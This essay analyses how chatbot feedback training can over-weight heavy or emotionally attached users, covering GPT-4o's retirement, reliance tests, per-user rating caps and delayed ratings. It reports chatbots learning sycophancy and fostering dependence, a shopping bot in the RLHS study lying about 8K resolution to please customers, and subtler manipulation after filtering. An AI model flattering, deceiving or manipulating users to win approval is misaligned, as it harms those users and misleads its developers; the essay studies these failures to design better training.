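On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and the company judged that its newer models now offered the warmth and creative help people had asked for. The protest had kept GPT-4o available to subscribers for about six months.

The 0.1% figure probably understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it, because free users did not have that option. If 5% of users had paid accounts, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access.

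The number of people involved is also uncertain. The earlier estimate of 100,000 was based on an assumed 100 million daily ChatGPT users, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries put the daily number in the hundreds of millions, which would make the group several times as large. Some of these people may not have reached GPT-4o in their most personal conversations. OpenAI had announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send some sensitive conversations to a different model, regardless of which model the user had selected.

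Supporters of GPT-4o protested again. When Altman appeared on a live podcast in February, a host said that thousands of messages about the model were arriving in the chat, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). As with ratings, the number of messages doesn't show how many people sent them. Some users built their own substitutes with the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI still sold to software developers.

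This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. It cited the tiny share of users who chose the model each day, a measure that counts people rather than messages. In August, the company had responded to how strongly people felt. Since then, it had released new models that it could point to in answer to at least some of their complaints.

OpenAI continued to adjust ChatGPT's tone. According to the company, a January 2026 update made GPT-5.2's default personality more conversational, and a February update made its answers more measured. In March, the company reduced teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…", which encourage users to send another message. It credited user feedback for improvements to tone in GPT-5.3, but did not say whether this meant ratings, complaints or surveys.

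### Tests for emotional reliance

OpenAI had warnings about its heaviest users before the April release. In March 2025, it published research with MIT linking heavy use to worse outcomes, and Altman and other leaders received strange emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no human had. The safety researchers suggested reminding people to take breaks during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the idea stalled for months, and that some employees considered the study too small and poorly designed. OpenAI introduced the reminders on August 4.

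By then, some families were blaming the chatbot for deaths. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, filed a wrongful-death suit in August 2025, and OpenAI faced five such suits by November. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. The suits contain allegations that courts have to test, and the 50 or so cases come from the newspaper's own reporting. Neither is evidence of whose ratings trained the model, so a person who talked to ChatGPT for hours a day may have been harmed by its flattery without having contributed to it.

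In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models. The tests check whether a model encourages exclusive attachment, and the company also tried to count the users who showed it. OpenAI also added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The section has the highest level of authority, so a user cannot override it by asking for a companion that discourages other relationships. Defenders of users' autonomy may object to that limit, but it gives the company a standard that doesn't depend on users' approval.

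OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* includes early results from the new test. On deliberately difficult conversations, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 complied with the company's guidelines 50.7% of the time, and the October version 97.6%. The table compares that improvement with two other estimates by OpenAI.

| How OpenAI judged the October model | Compared with | Reduction in unwanted replies |
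|---|---|---|
| Automated test of difficult conversations | GPT-5 from August | About 95% |
| Estimate from real conversations | GPT-5 from August | About 80% |
| Clinicians' ratings of difficult conversations | GPT-4o | 42% |

The clinicians saw a much smaller improvement, even though they compared the October model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had described in *Helping people when they need it most* as worse than the first version of GPT-5 at avoiding unhealthy reliance. The different baselines therefore don't explain the gap, though different sets of conversations might. The clinicians also disagreed with one another fairly often, reaching the same conclusion in 71% to 77% of cases across the mental health topics. A model that follows the company's guidelines almost perfectly may still give replies that some clinicians consider harmful.

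OpenAI later made the tests more realistic. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes tests in which simulated users hold long conversations with the model and adapt to its answers. These tests can reveal problems that develop slowly, such as a chatbot accepting the role of someone's only friend. The score is the percentage of the model's messages that comply with policy, which can make a long conversation look safer than it is. If 98% of messages complied and failures were independent, a conversation with 50 replies would have a 36% chance of containing no violations.

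The updated GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as its predecessor on emotional reliance but significantly worse on self-harm. OpenAI released it anyway, partly because it had seen no increase in undesirable replies on either subject, or on mental health more broadly, during online experiments. In April 2025, the company had also given favorable results from real users more weight than an internal warning. Those results had mainly shown that people liked the model and, according to employees, came back to it, whereas in 2026 OpenAI used the online experiments to check for harmful replies.

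## Limiting how much one user counts

A company can limit each person's influence on training without working out who is attached to its chatbot. It only has to know which ratings came from the same person.

### Weights, caps and random draws

Per-user weighting divides the weight of each rating by the number of ratings that person gave. Each rating from someone who gave 40 has a weight of 1/40, and a single rating from someone who gave only one has a weight of 1, so both people have the same total weight.

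A cap on each user's total weight is less strict. With a cap of five, ratings from anyone who gives five or fewer keep their full weight. For people who give more, the company either keeps five ratings at random or scales down the weights of all their ratings to total five. A company can also draw one rating at random from each user and train on those alone. If it makes a new draw for each pass through the data, the result comes close to per-user weighting.

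One formula covers both weights and caps. A reward model learns by reducing its total error on the ratings. If user i gives v_i ratings, and e_ij is the model's error on the j-th of them, a cap of c changes that total to:

Σ_i w_i Σ_j e_ij, with w_i = min(1, c / v_i)

A cap of one rating per user gives per-user weighting, and a cap higher than any user's number of ratings gives pooled weighting. In the invented goodnight example, two attached users gave 40 ratings each and the other 98 users gave one each. The last column of the table assumes the same idealized training as before, with even starting odds and a β of 0.1.

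| Cap per user | Attached users' share | Ratings in favor of the clingy reply | How often the trained model gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 62% | Over 99% |
| 12 | 19.7% | 49.8% | 48% |
| 5 | 9% | 45% | 10% |
| 1 | 2% | 41% | Under 3% |

A cap of five ratings per user reverses the result, even though an attached user can still count five times as much as anyone else. The cap works because the other users give only one rating each. Its effect also depends on the period it covers. Suppose the example covers four weeks, and the company allows five ratings a week instead of five in total. Each attached user could then give 20 ratings, together they would give 29% of all ratings, and the clingy reply would win with about 54%.

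Privacy researchers have studied caps for a different purpose. *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (2022) analyzes how to count things such as the words people use without exposing any one person. The uncapped count is the correct answer there, and the cap introduces an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/C as the cap C rises. A low cap adds little error when users resemble one another. A chatbot company that wants to know what the average user prefers has the opposite problem. In the goodnight example, the error grows as the cap rises.

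### Informative cluster size

Statisticians know this problem from medical data, where a "cluster" is a set of related observations, such as the pups in one litter or, here, all the ratings from one person. Cluster size is called informative when it is related to the outcome. Seaman, Pavlou and Copas (2014), in *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size*, give the example of pregnant animals exposed to a toxin. The most susceptible mothers may have more pups with birth defects, but they may also lose more fetuses and so have smaller litters. An average over all pups would then give too little weight to the mothers that the toxin harmed most.

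To define the problem exactly, pick one observation Y at random from a cluster of size N. Leaving other variables aside, cluster size is uninformative if:

E(Y | N) = E(Y) for every N

In the goodnight example, support for the clingy reply is 90% among people with 40 ratings and 40% among people with one rating, so the condition fails.

Hoffman, Sen and Weinberg (2001), in *Within-cluster resampling*, proposed drawing one observation at random from each cluster, analyzing the sample, repeating many times and averaging the results. Seaman and colleagues credit Williamson and colleagues, and Benhin and colleagues, with showing that a single analysis can estimate the same thing if it divides each cluster's contribution by the cluster's size. Lee, Kim and Skinner (2019), in *Within-cluster resampling for multilevel models under informative cluster size*, extended the method to draw a fixed number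 of observations from each cluster, which resembles training on the same number of ratings from each user.

Either average can be valid. *CRT-Estimands Framework*, consensus guidance on medical trials that randomize whole groups of people, explains that researchers may count every individual equally or every group equally, depending on what they want to know. Similarly, a company should count every answer equally if it wants to know how satisfying its average answer is, and every user equally if it wants to know what its average user prefers.

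Comparing the two averages also shows whether the choice matters. *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials* compared them in a medical trial called TRIGGER. For some outcomes, the estimates differed by more than 10%, always in the same direction, which would be unlikely by chance alone. A chatbot company could run the same check on its ratings before training. By the earlier covariance result, the averages will be close if prolific raters have ordinary tastes, and the company could then leave the weights unchanged.

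### Noise and lost detail

If prolific raters do have ordinary tastes, per-user weighting throws away useful information. When ratings are independent of one another, Seaman and colleagues give its efficiency relative to pooled weighting as approximately:

1 / (E(N) × E(1/N))

If half of users give one rating and half give four, this figure is 0.64, so 100 ratings are as informative as 64 would be under pooled weighting. In the goodnight example it is 0.57. If people's ratings were spread as unevenly as their use of ChatGPT, the earlier rough estimates would imply about 0.30 for workplace accounts and 0.14 for the donated histories.

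A company with millions of ratings might not notice the loss on common subjects, but it could have too few ratings left on rare ones. The loss is smaller when one person's ratings resemble each other.

People do not always rate consistently, which is a reason to keep more than one rating from each. In one dataset that Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, an annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. If only one of those ratings were kept at random, it could have been any of the three.

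In another dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) proposes giving more weight to annotators who prove more accurate. Either approach could give a careful expert more influence without rewarding the amount of feedback a person gives, though accuracy means little on matters of taste.

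Someone who reports 300 programming errors would lose 295 of those reports under a cap of five. The company could avoid this by exempting factual corrections it can check and applying the cap only to matters of taste.

For other kinds of feedback, a small number of items per person may preserve much of the benefit. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes training GPT-2, a small early language model, on emails from employees of the energy company Enron. The median sender had two emails in the training data and the most prolific had 5,049. In one method, the researchers took the same number of emails from each sender, repeating some if a sender had too few. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 23.0 with two emails per sender, 19.9 with five and 19.5 with ten.

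Most of the improvement had therefore come by the fifth email. The comparison doesn't show how much worse a model does with a quota than without one, and a person's ratings may be more or less repetitive than their emails. Chua and colleagues mainly wanted to protect privacy, so they added random noise during training. With ten emails per sender, training with even the weakest privacy guarantee they tested raised perplexity from 19.5 to 28.5. A company that only wants to limit each person's influence doesn't need to add that noise.

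Additional ratings from one person may not even help a model predict that person's ratings. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found no significant link between how many training annotations a person had supplied and how well models predicted their judgments. The models did better for people who agreed with others. These correlations don't prove that extra annotations were useless, but they suggest that unusual tastes are hard to learn even from someone who rates a lot.

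### Knowing which ratings belong together

A per-user limit conflicts with the privacy practice, described earlier, of separating ratings from accounts. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about who gave each rating, a broad class of statistical methods cannot reliably estimate how much users' preferences vary.

Anonymous IDs are enough, though, and Hicke and Tomlinson used them to follow people in their study of Bing Copilot. If a company deleted the IDs and kept only each rating's weight, ratings weighted 1/1,137 would still almost certainly come from the same person. Keeping five ratings at random avoids this because the remaining ratings all have the same weight.

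Accounts also don't correspond exactly to people, since a family may share one account and one person may have several. Telling people apart is harder without accounts. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) treats each scrambled internet address in WildChat as one person, even though some addresses probably belong to shared networks.

Under per-user weighting, each attached user in the example would need 13 accounts for the clingy reply to win. Few sincere users would create that many, but someone who wanted to manipulate the model could create them automatically. A limit per account therefore works better against enthusiastic users than against deliberate manipulation, unless the company also makes new accounts hard to create.

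### Tests on language models

No published study appears to have trained a chatbot on real users' ratings both with and without a limit per user. The closest work again comes from privacy research. In *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained reward models by averaging the updates from each user's ratings, then averaging the results across users. This gives each user equal weight in a training step. But they assigned every user the same number of ratings, 10 in one task and 50 in another, so there were no heavy users whose influence the method could reduce. The ratings came from public datasets of film reviews and summaries of Reddit posts.

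Their method also removes outliers to reduce the noise needed to protect privacy. At each step, it compares the change that one user's ratings would produce with the changes from the other users in the batch. It keeps the user if at least two-thirds of the others are similar, drops the user if fewer than half are, and otherwise decides at random. If attached users made up 2% of a batch and wanted something very different from everyone else, the method would discard all their ratings. It would do the same to any other small group with unusual needs, such as people who use a chatbot through a screen reader.

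Paid annotation is less useful for testing such limits because the work is more evenly spread. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset from 3,603 paid annotators in five countries. The most prolific annotator completed 249 conversations, about ten times the median of 26. Among Enron's senders, the same ratio was about 2,500.

Outside researchers often can't try different weights. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that few preference datasets with several annotators per comparison keep each person's labels, and that HelpSteer2 has no annotator identities. In the same study, replacing crowdworkers' judgments with experts' reversed 29.8% of the comparisons between answers but left the ranking of the six models unchanged. A company that looked only at overall scores after changing its weights could therefore miss large changes in how the chatbot treats people, so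 a test should also examine particular replies.

### Precedents at YouTube and Facebook

Recommendation systems had this problem before chatbots did. Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016) report in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* that YouTube generated a fixed number of training examples per user, which gave all users equal weight, and that this improved results with live users. A large company can therefore limit heavy users' influence and benefit by its own measures, though those measures don't show whether people were better off.

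Facebook considered a similar step in 2017, and its executives objected, according to *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020), a Wall Street Journal investigation that drew on internal documents and people familiar with the work. Facebook ranked posts partly by engagement, so a user who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 items had more influence than one who interacted with 15. The company's researchers found that hyperactive accounts were far more partisan than ordinary ones. Some hyperactive accounts were in use up to 20 hours a day, which suggested that they were bots or people working in shifts.

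Carlos Gomez Uribe, who led Facebook's newsfeed integrity team, championed a proposal called "Sparing Sharing" that would have reduced the spread of content hyperactive users disproportionately favored. Posts popular on the far right and far left would have lost the most reach, and users in the middle would have gained influence. Facebook's data scientists also expected the proposal to help against spam and coordinated manipulation.

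Joel Kaplan, the company's policy chief, and other executives resisted. According to people familiar with the discussion, Kaplan asked what would happen to a Girl Scout troop whose members shared a great deal to promote their cookies. Kaplan later told the reporters that he did not remember the example, but that he had worried about publishers with enthusiastic followings. Executives also worried that some of the proposed changes to Facebook would affect conservatives more than others, at a time when the company faced accusations of political bias. Uribe acknowledged that his proposals would do so in the United States, but said the opposite was true in other countries.

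Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, heard both sides in a short meeting. He approved the proposal but told the team to cut its weighting by 80%, and signaled that he did not want more projects like it. Uribe left within the year. Horwitz and Seetharaman don't report what effect the weakened version had.

Facebook's researchers had measured both how active accounts were and what they favored, and outsiders lack such evidence for chatbots. The proposal also differed from a cap on ratings because it reduced the reach of certain posts rather than each person's contribution to training. But Kaplan's objection applies to both. A rule that treats everyone alike can still affect one group the most, and for a general assistant that group might be programmers who report many errors rather than people in love with the chatbot.

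### What limits leave in place

A cap on ratings does not reduce flattery that every group likes equally, and it does not affect decisions that a company bases on return visits or public protests.

Limits would also leave some reward for targeting vulnerable users, though a smaller one. In the earlier gambling example, a cap of five would cut the gain from indulging only vulnerable users from 22.5 percentage points to 4.6. Indulging users who showed a sign of vulnerability would then produce a gain only if that sign were at least about six times as common among vulnerable users as among others. Limits would therefore protect some people the chatbot might mistake for vulnerable users, but they would do little for someone whose vulnerability was plain from the conversation.

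Equal weights can also mean that a minority never gets the answers it prefers. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) gives the example of a choice that divides users 51% to 49%. A model that can't distinguish the two groups can always give the majority's answer, or it can alternate and disappoint everyone about half the time. The paper therefore proposes reward models that adapt to each user. That could give attached users the warmth they want, but it would also let the model treat them differently from other users, which is how targeting harms people.

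### Asking for ratings later

A company could address momentary approval directly by asking people to rate an answer after seeing its consequences. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping chatbot. The chatbot could see the features and prices of three products, while a simulated customer had to ask about them. Customers scored 0 if they bought nothing and −1 if they bought a product without the feature they needed. Those who got what they needed scored between 0 and 1, with a lower score the more they overpaid.

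When the customers rated the conversation immediately, training made them more satisfied, but their actual results got worse until the average score was negative. In one case, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer wanted, although neither did. The researchers then had a language model simulate what happened after the purchase and show the customer the outcome before asking for a rating. This improved both satisfaction and actual results. The pattern also held for restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses, and a study with human participants supported the benefits.

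Emotional support is harder to judge this way than a television, whose resolution a customer can check. Nobody can easily check whether a consoling answer led someone to neglect a friend. A simulation would have to predict the effect on a relationship from one person's account of it. Waiting for the real outcome may not be enough either, since people in the three-week trial described earlier kept approving of the affirming chatbot.

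Later ratings also depend on who answers. YouTube surveys viewers about videos they have watched and counts only the time spent on videos rated four or five stars, but it notes that not everyone responds. For a chatbot, the people who respond after a month may be those still devoted to it. If attached users made up 2% of all users, and half of them answered but only 5% of the others did, attached users would supply 17% of the answers, even with one answer per person.

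### Leaving out dependent conversations

Another option is for the company to use a classifier to flag conversations that show emotional dependence, and exclude their ratings from the reward model's training data. The chatbot would still talk to these users as usual. In principle, this removes both their extra weight and the incentive to target them. Unlike delayed ratings, it requires the company to judge who is dependent, and it leaves other users' preference for flattery in the data.

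Excluding conversations that seem to show dependence would often remove the wrong ones, because dependence is rare. If 0.3% of rated conversations show it, and a classifier catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest, about four-fifths of the excluded conversations would show no dependence. Many of these would probably come from people discussing a death or a breakup, so the reward model would learn less about how to answer them.

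No published study appears to have tested this kind of exclusion on real ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* did not heavily filter its data on Love reactions, partly to avoid introducing unexpected biases. Exclusion would also remove complaints a company should want to hear, such as a dependent user's thumbs-down for a chatbot that begged them not to leave.

The company could reduce that loss by keeping the conversations and replacing only the ratings. Trained annotators, or a model given written principles, could rate the replies, as Anthropic did with artificial conversations about relationships. A classifier would still miss some dependent users, and the chatbot could learn to please them in ways the classifier doesn't detect. In the simulated therapy experiments, filtering out harmful conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation.
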